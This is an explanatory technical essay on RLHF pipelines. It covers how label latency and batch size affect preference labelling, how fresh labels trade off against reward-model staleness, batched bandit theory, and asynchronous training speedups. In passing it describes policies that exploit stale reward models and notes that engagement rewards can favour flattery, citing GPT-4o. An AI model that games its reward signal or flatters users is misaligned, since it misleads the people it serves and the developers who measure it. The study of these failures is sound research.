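A product with many users can also get judgements from them, often within minutes, when they press thumbs-up buttons, ask for a new answer or stop replying. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such signals to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. In each cycle it collected conversations with the current model, paid annotators to judge responses, fitted reward models, trained a new policy and tested the candidates.

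One of the signals was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Meta could collect such signals very quickly from millions of interactions, but new versions still took weeks, partly because of testing. After the public launch, each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, which compares how randomly chosen groups of users behave when given different versions. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased engagement. A faster cycle that skipped the test could have built later versions on the one that did not.

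The signals were also noisy, even after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues therefore kept the annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They tried five user signals and used two, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. They regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

Engagement is also an imperfect measure of preference. Someone may keep chatting because a character flatters them, or leave because the answer was exactly what they needed. As with the flattery in GPT-4o, collecting the same signal faster would not correct this mismatch.

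A developer could skip the reward model and use each user's reaction directly as the reward for the response that prompted it. There would be no reward model to go stale, and the age of the responses would count as policy lag. But the policy could learn only from responses that users had seen, so every experimental version would have to be released to the public. A reward model avoids this because it can score millions of responses that no user ever sees.

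### The parts of label latency

Judging the responses is only one of the stages between sampling them and using a refitted reward model. The example below has a team of 20 annotators and a batch of 9,000 comparisons:

| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
| Sampling | The current policy writes the pairs of responses | 3 |
| Queue | The pairs wait until annotators are free | 24 |
| Labelling | The annotators compare pairs for five hours a day each | 72 |
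| Quality control | The team measures agreement and removes bad labels | 24 |
| Fitting | The team trains several candidate reward models | 9 |
| Validation | The team tests the candidates and puts the best one to use | 12 |
| Total | | 144 |

The hours are invented, but the labelling time assumes a realistic two minutes per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours to label the 65,000 comparisons in their training set. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took about two minutes or more. Their labellers also wrote what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which helped to expose ambiguities but took extra time.

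Sampling is fast when the policy generates its responses in advance, but in a chat interface the annotator has to wait for each one. Some of Bai and colleagues' models generated several responses, typically 16, and showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Annotators pointed out that these models were slower to use, and the researchers raised the annotators' pay to compensate.

According to Lambert, buyers have to book annotators for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team that would rather label a later checkpoint can't always postpone the work, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance, so some teams pay for labels on responses from models they have little confidence in. Labels can also go stale after delivery if the training pipeline isn't ready to use them.

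More careful checking makes the later stages longer. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This triples the work, so they usually collected one label per comparison. When fitting a reward model, they tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random starting points, then kept the version that did best on validation data. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test its reward models.

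### Why developers wait for a full batch

One obstacle to refitting the reward model very often, such as after every hundred labels, is that it takes many answers to tell whether a labeller is doing a good job. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare people's answers. At that rate, a labeller has to do 500 to 1,000 comparisons to answer 100 shared questions, which takes 17 to 33 hours at two minutes per comparison. Even then, an agreement rate of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A reward model refitted every few hours would be trained on many labels from people whose work nobody had yet been able to assess.

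Annotators also need training. Stiennon and colleagues paid new labellers to work through a shared set of examples, explained their own choices on some of them, and kept the people who were fast and accurate enough. In the commercial contracts that Lambert describes, the first weeks are spent on calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. Instructions change as well. Nie and colleagues revised their questions when the model gained new features or developed new faults, which is easier to do between batches than halfway through one.

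Labellers' standards can drift. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a fixed older model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in the older model's win rate would probably mean that the labellers had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check needs enough answers per batch to distinguish a real change from chance.

Refitting the models also limits the pace, because the compute it takes depends little on how many labels are new. Ziegler and colleagues trained each reward model from the original language model on all the labels collected so far, so a refit for 100 new labels would have taken almost as much compute as one for 3,000. Bai and colleagues trained new policies as well as new reward models in each round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* uses large batches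 because updating the language model is expensive, and its explanation does not mention annotators.

Batches also make experiments easier to repeat. Researchers can train two policies on the same saved labels, with one setting changed, and compare the results. With live labelling, each policy writes different responses and receives different labels, so any difference in the results could come from the setting or from the labels.

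### How old are the labels in use?

Let $L$ be the label latency and $I$ the refresh interval, both in days. If the policy writes a batch of responses on day 0, the reward model fitted to their labels goes into service on day $L$. The next batch starts on day $I$, and its reward model takes over on day $L + I$. The labels' age, counted from the day the policy wrote the responses, therefore rises from $L$ to $L + I$ while the reward model is in use. The average is

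$$\frac{1}{I}\int_0^I (L + t)\,dt = L + \frac{I}{2}$$

This is the age of the newest labels. Most developers keep earlier batches in the training data as well, and those are older still.

With a latency of 6 days and weekly refreshes, the age runs from 6 to 13 days and averages 9.5. Daily refreshes lower the average to 6.5 days, with several batches in progress at once. Hourly refreshes would lower the average by less than another half day, because no refresh interval can bring the age below the latency, $L$.

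Smaller batches do help in another way, because people finish them sooner. Suppose the 20 annotators in the example always have work and complete 3,000 comparisons a day. Labelling a batch then takes exactly one refresh interval. If the other stages take $F$ days, the latency is $F + I$, and the average age becomes

$$F + I + \frac{I}{2} = F + \frac{3I}{2}$$

The other stages in the example take three days in total. Batches of 9,000 give an average age of 7.5 days, and batches of 3,000 reduce it to 4.5 days. Batches of 300 would reduce it to about 3.2 days, but the team would have to start a new nine-hour fit roughly every two and a half hours. More annotators or smaller batches can't bring the average below three days unless they also shorten the queue. Otherwise, the developer has to speed up the checks and the fitting, or replace people with AI judges, which make their own errors.

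### When training outruns the labels

A delay matters more the further the policy moves during it. Suppose the policy moves its tolerable distance, the $d^*$ of the previous section, in 17 hours of training, while a label round takes 144 hours, as in the example. These proportions are realistic. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and each iteration took about 330 seconds for its 70-billion-parameter model, so a run of that model took 18 to 37 hours, while new labels came in weekly.

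If training continues at full speed and the distance keeps growing at the same rate, the policy will have moved 8.5 times the tolerable distance by the time the new labels are ready. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, after 46 hours the policy is already worse than it was at the start of the round. The new reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the responses it was trained on are by then 144 hours of training out of date.

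The developer can pause training after 17 hours, have people label responses from the stopped policy, and resume when the new reward model is ready. The cycle takes 161 hours, and the policy trains for 11% of that time. Each reward model is first used on the same policy whose responses people labelled. The machines can run other jobs during the pause, so the main drawback is the added calendar time. Ziegler and colleagues designed their live system to pause training when labels fell behind. Training in batches with a frozen reward model works similarly.

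Developers can also slow the policy down, for example with a lower learning rate. With daily refreshes, the labels in use are at most 168 hours old, so a tenth of the original speed keeps the policy within the tolerable distance. However, the policy will already have covered 85% of that distance when each reward model goes into service. The remaining 15% brings only about 1% of the gain, because the gold score rises fastest at the beginning of the curve. An even slower policy does better because it moves less while waiting for each reward model. On this curve, the best steady speed is about a twenty-fifth of the original.

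Developers can also sample responses partway through a run and keep training while people label them. If they sample the pairs four hours before the policy reaches its limit, the new reward model arrives four hours earlier than if they had waited until the end of the run. But the policy has trained for four more hours since the pairs were sampled, so the new reward model is useful for 13 hours instead of 17. Once this pattern is established, the policy trains for 13 hours in every 153, a smaller share of the time than with a simple pause.

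In general, if the tolerable distance takes $T$ hours of training, and training goes on for $m$ hours after sampling, the share of time spent training is

$$\frac{T - m}{T + L - 2m}$$

with $L$ now in hours and one batch in progress at a time. The share rises with $m$ only if $L$ is smaller than $T$. If labelling took six hours instead of six days, sampling six hours before the limit would let training run without a break. Even then the benefit is smaller than the extra training time suggests, because what is lost is the productive stretch right after a refresh.

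The table estimates the gain from each option, taking the most that a policy can gain from one reward model as 1:

| Option | Tolerable distance already used when a new reward model starts | Gain per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause after 17 hours | 0% | 1.0 |
| Sample four hours before the limit | 24% | 0.5 |
| Train at 1/25 speed, refresh daily | 34% | 0.4 |
| Train at 1/10 speed, refresh daily | 85% | 0.1 |

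The estimates assume that the benefit of each further step depends only on how far the policy is from the one whose responses people labelled. They also rely on the steep start of Gao and colleagues' curve, its least reliable part, and this reliance favours pausing. A shorter label round or a different curve could change the ranking.

Labelling mid-run checkpoints can also keep the labelled responses diverse. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so labels on the final policy alone may cover a narrow range of responses. Partly for this reason, Bai and colleagues gave their workers several checkpoints from different stages of training at once.

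## What is gained by smaller and more frequent labelling batches?

Refreshing labels more often could help in two ways. Labels on the current policy's responses may teach the reward model more, because they compare answers the policy might give next. For example, a policy that has stopped making arithmetic mistakes gains little from more labels on bad arithmetic. Frequent refreshes also leave the policy less room to exploit the reward model, and the $\beta d \log k$ term in Gao and colleagues' formula describes this gain.

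The difference matters because stopping early also gives some protection, but it doesn't teach the reward model anything.

### From one batch to an update every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four labelling schemes at Google DeepMind. Each started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and drew on 200,000 training prompts, with one preference label per prompt. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator sampled each preference from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the higher-scoring response sometimes lost.

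The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 unseen prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Scheme | Whose responses get labels | How the models learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | One reward model, then one policy | The baseline, with up to 200,000 labels |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, in batches of 25,600 | Both models start again after each batch, using all labels so far | Better than offline; no separate figure |
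| Online | The current policy's, in batches of 64 | Small updates to both models after each batch | Better than offline; no separate figure |
| Information-directed | The current policy's, in batches of 64, using the pairs whose labels should be most informative | As online, with an added model of uncertainty | Fewer than 20,000 labels match offline's 200,000 |

The tenfold saving therefore applies only to the last scheme. Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for all four but state no label saving for the other three. According to a review of the work in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, periodic and plain online RLHF help but do not close the gap.

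The comparison doesn't isolate batch size either. The online scheme samples sixteen responses per prompt and trains the policy partly on those the reward model scores highest and lowest, while the periodic scheme trains the policy on random pairs. Only the online scheme uses a modified update rule. The researchers say that periodic RLHF improves but needs more compute as the batches shrink, but they tested it at only one batch size.

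Exploitation probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. For the offline scheme, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the one with the best win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The offline results therefore come from policies stopped near their peak, so the saving reflects a higher peak rather than an avoided decline. Fresh labels can raise the peak by teaching the reward model more or by letting the policy move further before the scores become unreliable, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

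The researchers also project a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between schemes. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows as a power of $n$ that depends on the ratio of the two values of $b$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. Even the measured saving relies on one simulator, which both supplied the labels and judged the results.

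### Collapse with fresh labels

Frequent labelling did not keep training stable by itself. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint recovered some of the progress, and a lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but both gave worse results than the paper's remedy, an "affirmative nudge" that adds a small positive constant to the learning signal.

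The update works on pairs of responses. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that response $Y$ beats response $Y'$. The learner changes the log-probability of $Y$ in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. It then takes the same pair in reverse order, and the signal for $Y'$ is

$$(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The two signals cancel, so the better response goes up exactly as hard as the worse one goes down. Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to both leaves a total of $2\varepsilon$. With an invented $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the change looks like this:

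| Probability that $Y$ is better | Signals without the nudge | Signals with the nudge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | +0.20 and −0.20 | +0.25 and −0.15 |
| 0.52 | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.07 and +0.03 |

The learner still lowers the probability of the worse response, though less strongly, when the reward model scores one response clearly higher than the other, but it raises the probability of both when the scores are nearly equal.

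Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why, though their sampling method suggests a mechanism. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, and some of that probability can go to odd wording. When the policy generates candidate responses, it picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most likely. Wording outside the top five never reaches the judge or the reward model, so neither can correct it directly. Over thousands of updates, enough probability could shift to such wording to spoil the policy. The penalty in this update wouldn't reverse the shift, because it ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights, and that average drifts too.

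The nudge pulls the policy back towards the kind of response it samples. This depends on the top-five rule. If the candidates were ordinary samples from the full policy $\pi$, a constant signal would have no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\varepsilon \nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \varepsilon \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

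For samples from the top-five version, $q$, the average is $-\varepsilon \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ instead. Following it moves $\pi$ towards $q$, which lowers the probability of wording outside the top five. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses complicates this explanation, which nobody has tested experimentally.

Stale labels are very unlikely to have caused the collapse, since the reward model had just been trained on the current policy's responses. Reward exploitation may not have caused it either. The researchers describe a falling win rate but not what happened to the reward model's own scores, and the nudge fixes the problem without changing how the reward model is trained.

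### Choosing which pairs to label

The information-directed scheme is designed to avoid labelling comparisons whose outcomes are already predictable. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, and each estimates which response would win a comparison. Together they add well under 5% to the model's size. For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the simulator labels the pair on which the networks' estimates differ most.

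In one example prompt, the task is to decide whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would provide little evidence about which answer is right. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

Smaller batches should make choosing informative pairs more useful. Suppose the networks' predictions differ on whether judges like bullet points. With 64 labels per batch, a few comparisons can resolve this before the developer chooses the next batch. If the developer had to choose 25,600 pairs in advance, thousands might test the same point. Asghari and colleagues did not try informative pairs with the periodic scheme, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving depends on small batches.

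Choosing pairs well can help even when the policy isn't changing. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed, trained only the reward model, and reached high performance with far fewer queries. Their best method was double Thompson sampling, which picks two plausible versions of the reward model at random and compares the response each scores highest. Because the language model stayed fixed, the gain must come from more informative labels.

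A poor rule for choosing which responses to compare can fail even if the learner updates after every label. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. They use the algorithm from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, which favours responses whose scores are uncertain relative to a fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is the good response and early sampling misses it, both bad responses stay uncertain. The algorithm then keeps comparing the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

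Li and Yan prove that with a probability of at least 16%, the policy's value stays at least half a point below the optimum for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ labels, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 labels. Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The proof that it learns efficiently covers only a simplified problem without prompts.

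There is also evidence against selection. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a strong language model in place of a human expert and gave its gradings to a weaker model that acted as the reward model. Picking responses that the weaker model graded inconsistently, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. But they were choosing five or ten examples from a pool of about 100 to improve a grading prompt, which is very different from choosing thousands of training pairs.

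### How few rounds can be enough?

Theorists have studied how often a learner needs to see results before choosing what to test next. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) places this problem between offline learning, where the learner never adapts, and online learning, where it can adapt after every trial. Updating in a few rounds is often nearly as good as updating continuously.

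The dueling bandit problem is the closest simple model of preference labelling. A learner has $K$ options and can have a noisy judge compare any two. The goal is to find the best option without using many of the $T$ comparisons on poor ones. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies a learner that gets the judge's answers in at most $B$ batches.

One of their algorithms compares every remaining pair several times per round, then drops any option that has clearly lost to another. Each round uses more comparisons per pair than the last. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the amount by which the best option's chance of beating option $j$ exceeds 50%. The regret, which adds up how inferior the compared options were, is on average at most

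$$3K\,T^{1/B}\log(6TK^2B)\sum_{j:\,\epsilon_j>0}\frac{1}{\epsilon_j}$$

The result requires more than one round and an option that at least ties with every other option. It also assumes that the judge's preferences never change.

The factor $T^{1/B}$ is the main cost of waiting for a batch. An option may narrowly survive one round and then take part in $T^{1/B}$ times as many comparisons in the next before the learner can drop it. With $T$ = 200,000, the number of prompts that Asghari and colleagues used, the factor falls quickly:

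| Rounds | $T^{1/B}$ |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 447 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 8 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 3,125 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first dozen rounds. With about $\log T$ rounds, or 12 here, the bound nearly matches the best known result for updating after every comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the $T^{1/B}$ factor in the worst case. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) tightens the bound for long runs, still with only about $\log T$ rounds.

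The growing batches differ from common practice. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the weekly labelling of chat models as batches of equal size. In the bandit problem, the early batches should be small, because the learner still has little information and would waste much of a large batch.

For RLHF itself, Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that two rounds can be enough. Their theorem, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), makes these assumptions:

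- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$.
- The reward model is able to represent the true rewards exactly.
- The reference policy's responses are varied enough. If two candidate reward models nearly agree on them, they also nearly agree on every other response, apart from a constant shift for each prompt. The squared disagreement is at most $D^2$ times the average on the reference policy's responses.
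- Developers can find the best-fitting reward model and the policy that is exactly optimal for it.

Developers first collect $m$ labels on the reference policy's responses, fit a reward model and train a policy. They then collect $n$ labels on the new policy's responses, refit the reward model on both sets, and train the final policy. In the notation used here, with $\beta$ for the KL penalty, the required numbers grow as

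$$m \sim \frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,e^R \log\frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad n \sim \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\,e^R \log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

Here $N$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. With probability at least $1 - 6\delta$, the final policy's penalised reward is within a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ of the best possible value.

The KL penalty makes this possible. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. After the first round, the estimated reward is within $\beta$ of the truth for every response, so the error changes the exponent by at most 1. Zhao and colleagues show that no response is then more than $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely under the final policy as it was in the second round, so the second set of labels can't become badly stale.

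### Where the theory stops applying

The theorem's label counts are enormous with the weak penalties that developers often use. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value in Bai and colleagues' experiments, $1/\beta^2$ is a million. If rewards range over 10 points, $e^R$ is about 22,000. Real training needs far fewer labels than these worst-case figures, but because of them the theorem can't justify a two-round schedule for such a run. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* describes exponential growth with the reward range as a problem for all earlier online RLHF algorithms, and proposes an algorithm that avoids it.

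The assumption about the reference policy also matters because a language model may almost never produce the best answer before training, so its first responses give the reward model no examples of it. In a related problem, where an agent makes a sequence of decisions, *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the necessary number of rounds grows at least as $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features needed to describe a situation. $\log\log d$ grows very slowly, from 1.9 for a thousand features to 3.0 for a billion, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for every problem. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a schedule whose number of rounds grows with the length of the decision sequence, plus a similarly slow-growing term.

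The bandit results are also limited because they assume a fixed list of options, so the learner can stop testing an option once it has clearly lost. A language model's possible responses are practically unlimited, and training keeps making new ones likely. Early comparisons therefore can't rule out habits that the policy picks up later.

Most importantly, Zhao and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly. Under this assumption, enough varied labels will shrink its errors everywhere, leaving no lasting errors on unfamiliar responses for a policy to exploit. The theory is therefore much more informative about how many rounds are needed for learning than about how many are needed to prevent exploitation.

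### Smaller batches and protection

Ye and Benton's experiments come closer to testing protection. They trained a policy until a refresh was due, had the simulated expert grade its latest responses, updated the reward model and resumed training. The expert gave scores and written feedback on single responses rather than preference labels, but the cycle was the same. For each schedule, they measured the policy's improvement as a fraction of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

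| Policy and task | Initial gradings | Gradings per refresh | Steps between refreshes | Share of improvement achieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5, research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | All |
| Haiku 4.5, research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | All |
| Qwen3-8B, short stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | All |
| Qwen3-8B, short stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, short stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |

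For Haiku, halving the number of gradings without changing the interval did not hurt performance. For Qwen, cutting it by two thirds made little difference, although Ye and Benton compensated by training the reward model on each grading more times. Qwen did best with the least frequent refreshes, but that schedule also had by far the most gradings. Ye and Benton attribute the worse results of schedules with fewer gradings mainly to unstable training. They say their results were generally robust to reasonable changes in the interval, though they ran each method only once or twice.

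These reward models learned to write out the expert's reasoning before giving a score. A version trained only on the scores, with as much data as the largest Qwen schedule, did much worse. Each refresh restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy was exploiting it again within 200 steps. Refreshing every 800 steps would leave such a model unreliable for at least three quarters of training. This is the clearest case here for refreshing more often to protect against exploitation, and it also shows that a better reward model can reduce the need to do so.

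Checking for exploitation also uses labels. In Ye and Benton's prompt-based runs, the expert graded 100 responses after every 50 training steps to see whether quality had fallen. These checks and choosing between grading prompts took most of the budget, which was about 3,000 gradings in one of the Qwen runs. Testing checkpoints in the offline scheme from Asghari and colleagues' study would also use many labels if people did the judging. A full run has about 20 saved checkpoints, and testing each on 1,000 prompts would take about 20,000 comparisons.

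### The missing delay

Asghari and colleagues' simulator returns labels immediately, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of label latency. With human annotators, the wait could cancel the benefit of small batches. The 20 annotators in the label-latency example could judge a batch of 64 pairs in about six and a half minutes. But if the other stages still took three days per batch, and training waited each time, collecting 20,000 labels would take 313 batches and more than two and a half years.

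Live labelling could avoid most of that wait, but with the quality-control problems that Ziegler and colleagues ran into. If it cut the time from sampling to a refitted reward model to an hour, the team could keep about nine batches in progress and continue training, with each set of labels arriving about nine updates late. The networks that choose informative pairs would also lack the labels from the last nine batches, so some of the pairs they chose would be redundant. Asghari and colleagues did not test such a delay, so it is unknown how much of the tenfold saving would remain.

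## How does asynchronous RLHF work, and how much time does it save?

Asynchronous RLHF generates new responses while the learner is still training on earlier ones. Synchronous RLHF alternates between generation and training, which leaves expensive hardware idle. Running them at the same time often cuts training time by a third to a half, but it doesn't reduce the time people take to compare responses.

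### Why taking turns wastes hardware

Generation and training use graphics processors (GPUs) differently. In generation, the policy produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory, so it is efficient only when it works on many responses at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured this on one GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model. Output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to 128, so generating 128 responses took little longer than generating a few. Training processes many tokens of finished responses at once, but it needs extra memory for the calculations that change the weights.

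Engineers have therefore written separate software for training and generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular library for generation, produced short responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as Transformers, a popular library for training.

A synchronous pipeline has to work around this difference. It can use the training library for both jobs, which makes generation very slow. It can also give generation and training separate GPUs, but then each set waits while the other works. A more elaborate approach converts the model back and forth on the same GPUs. Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner does this quickly, but the generation software occupies memory that training could use. This approach is also hard to maintain. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers took a month and a half to adapt NeMo-Aligner to a newer version of its generation software,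 and the next version came out the same week.

Unequal response lengths also waste time. A synchronous learner can't start until the policy finishes the longest response in the batch. As the shorter responses finish, each GPU has fewer left to generate and runs less efficiently. The waste is small for 50-word summaries but large for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

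### The most that overlapping can save

Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, give a simple formula for the time per step. If generation takes $T_{\text{gen}}$ and training takes $T_{\text{train}}$, then

$$T_{\text{sync}} = T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \approx \max(T_{\text{gen}},\, T_{\text{train}})$$

The asynchronous step takes as long as the slower job, because the faster one finishes in the meantime. Two invented examples show how much the balance matters:

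| | Generation | Training | Synchronous step | Asynchronous step | Time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 30 s | 30 s | 60 s | 30 s | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 50 s | 10 s | 60 s | 50 s | 17% |

Under this formula, overlapping can never save more than half the time.

The formula assumes that generation and training each use the same GPUs in the synchronous and asynchronous versions. But a synchronous pipeline could use every GPU for generation and then every GPU for training. Suppose ten GPUs have 300 GPU-seconds of generation and 300 GPU-seconds of training to do. If all ten work on generation and then on training, each job takes 30 seconds, for a total of 60. If five generate while the other five train, both jobs take 60 seconds, so overlapping them saves no time.

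Asynchronous training saves time because real GPUs don't divide work that neatly. Piché and colleagues calculated throughput for 128 GPUs, with response lengths spread evenly from very short to the maximum. When all 128 alternate between generation and training, they generate only 18.3 tokens per unit of time during the generation phase, because each GPU has few responses to work on and the number shrinks as responses finish. If 44 GPUs instead generate continuously, starting a new response whenever one finishes, they produce 16.9, and the other 84 can train all the time. The whole asynchronous pipeline therefore processes 16.9 tokens per unit of time, 1.57 times the synchronous pipeline's 10.7.

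### Training one step behind

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the simplest asynchronous design, in which the learner is always one batch behind the generator:

| Step | Learner | Generator |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | Version 0 of the policy writes batch A |
| 2 | Trains version 0 on batch A, producing version 1 | Version 0 writes batch B |
| 3 | Trains version 1 on batch B, producing version 2 | Version 1 writes batch C |
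| 4 | Trains version 2 on batch C, producing version 3 | Version 2 writes batch D |

At the end of each step, the generator sends its responses to the learner and the learner sends its new weights to the generator. From step 3 onwards, the learner trains on responses generated with the previous version of the weights, so the policy lag is one update. A frozen reward model scores each batch just before the learner trains on it. This design was later used to train Tülu 3, a family of open models.

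The first test was on summarizing Reddit posts, with policies of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four GPUs. The asynchronous version matched the synchronous one in quality, and at 2.8 billion parameters it was about 25% faster. Part of that gain came from faster software, because the synchronous version generated summaries with Transformers on all four GPUs, while the asynchronous version generated them with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the other three. The experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of running asynchronously.

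The later tests were fairer in this respect because both versions generated responses with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the rest. One test trained a chatbot from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight GPUs. The other trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The paper describes the chatbot run as 38% faster and the GSM8K run as 68% faster. The 38% is a cut in time and the 68% is a gain in speed, so the two savings are much closer than they look:

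| Run | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Gain in speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot, online DPO, main results | 230 | 142 | 38% | 62% |
| Chatbot, online DPO, appendix | 213 | 154 | 28% | 38% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 | 446 | 12% | 14% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 | 129 | 41% | 69% |

The times are in minutes, although the main chatbot results omit the unit. With online DPO, both versions of the chatbot beat human-written answers in 57.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On GSM8K, the two versions solved 52.2% and 52.6% of problems.

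The main text and the appendix give different figures for what appears to be the same chatbot comparison. In the appendix's breakdown, each of the 233 synchronous steps took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training, or about 210 minutes in total. With perfect overlap, each step would have taken 33 seconds and the run 128 minutes. But running the two jobs together slowed generation to 26 seconds and training to 39, so the run took about 151 minutes. This breakdown fits the appendix's totals, so 28% is the safer estimate of the time saved.

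Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest two reasons for the slowdown. Generation and training ran as two threads of one Python program, which can execute only one thread's instructions at a time. Copying the new weights to the generator also held up training. The same overheads appeared on GSM8K, where each step would have taken 12.9 seconds with perfect overlap but actually took 15.1.

PPO saved much less time because it also trains a value model, so training took up most of the run. Generation took about 80 minutes in the synchronous online DPO run. If it took about as long with PPO, overlapping generation with training could have saved at most 16% of the 507 minutes.

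These comparisons may overstate the benefit of asynchrony, since one group of GPUs always sat idle in the synchronous version. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably outperform their set-up.

### When one side is slower

A pipeline is generation-bound if the learner waits for responses, which happens when responses are long or rewards are slow. It is training-bound if the generator waits for the learner, which happens when the value model is large or responses are short. Idle GPUs cost as much as busy ones, so Noukhovitch and colleagues looked for ways to use the idle ones.

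In a generation-bound pipeline, the learner can train on each batch more than once. In tests of one, two and three updates per batch on the summarisation task, the extra updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of responses with policies of 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They also moved the policy further from its starting point, with a larger KL distance at any given win rate.

Their summarisation runs with 2.8-billion-parameter policies were training-bound. Training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so the generator was idle half the time. They used the spare time to sample four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained only on the best and worst according to the reward model. The training step stayed the same size, but the score gap between the two responses roughly doubled, which gave the learner a clearer signal. With half the learning rate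 and half the steps, the policy reached the same gold win rate in just over half the time.

This made the run 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, saving 60% of the time. (The paper's introduction calls it "250% faster", which would mean 3.5 times as fast.) It also again led to a larger KL distance at the same win rate. This difference shrank with larger policies but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

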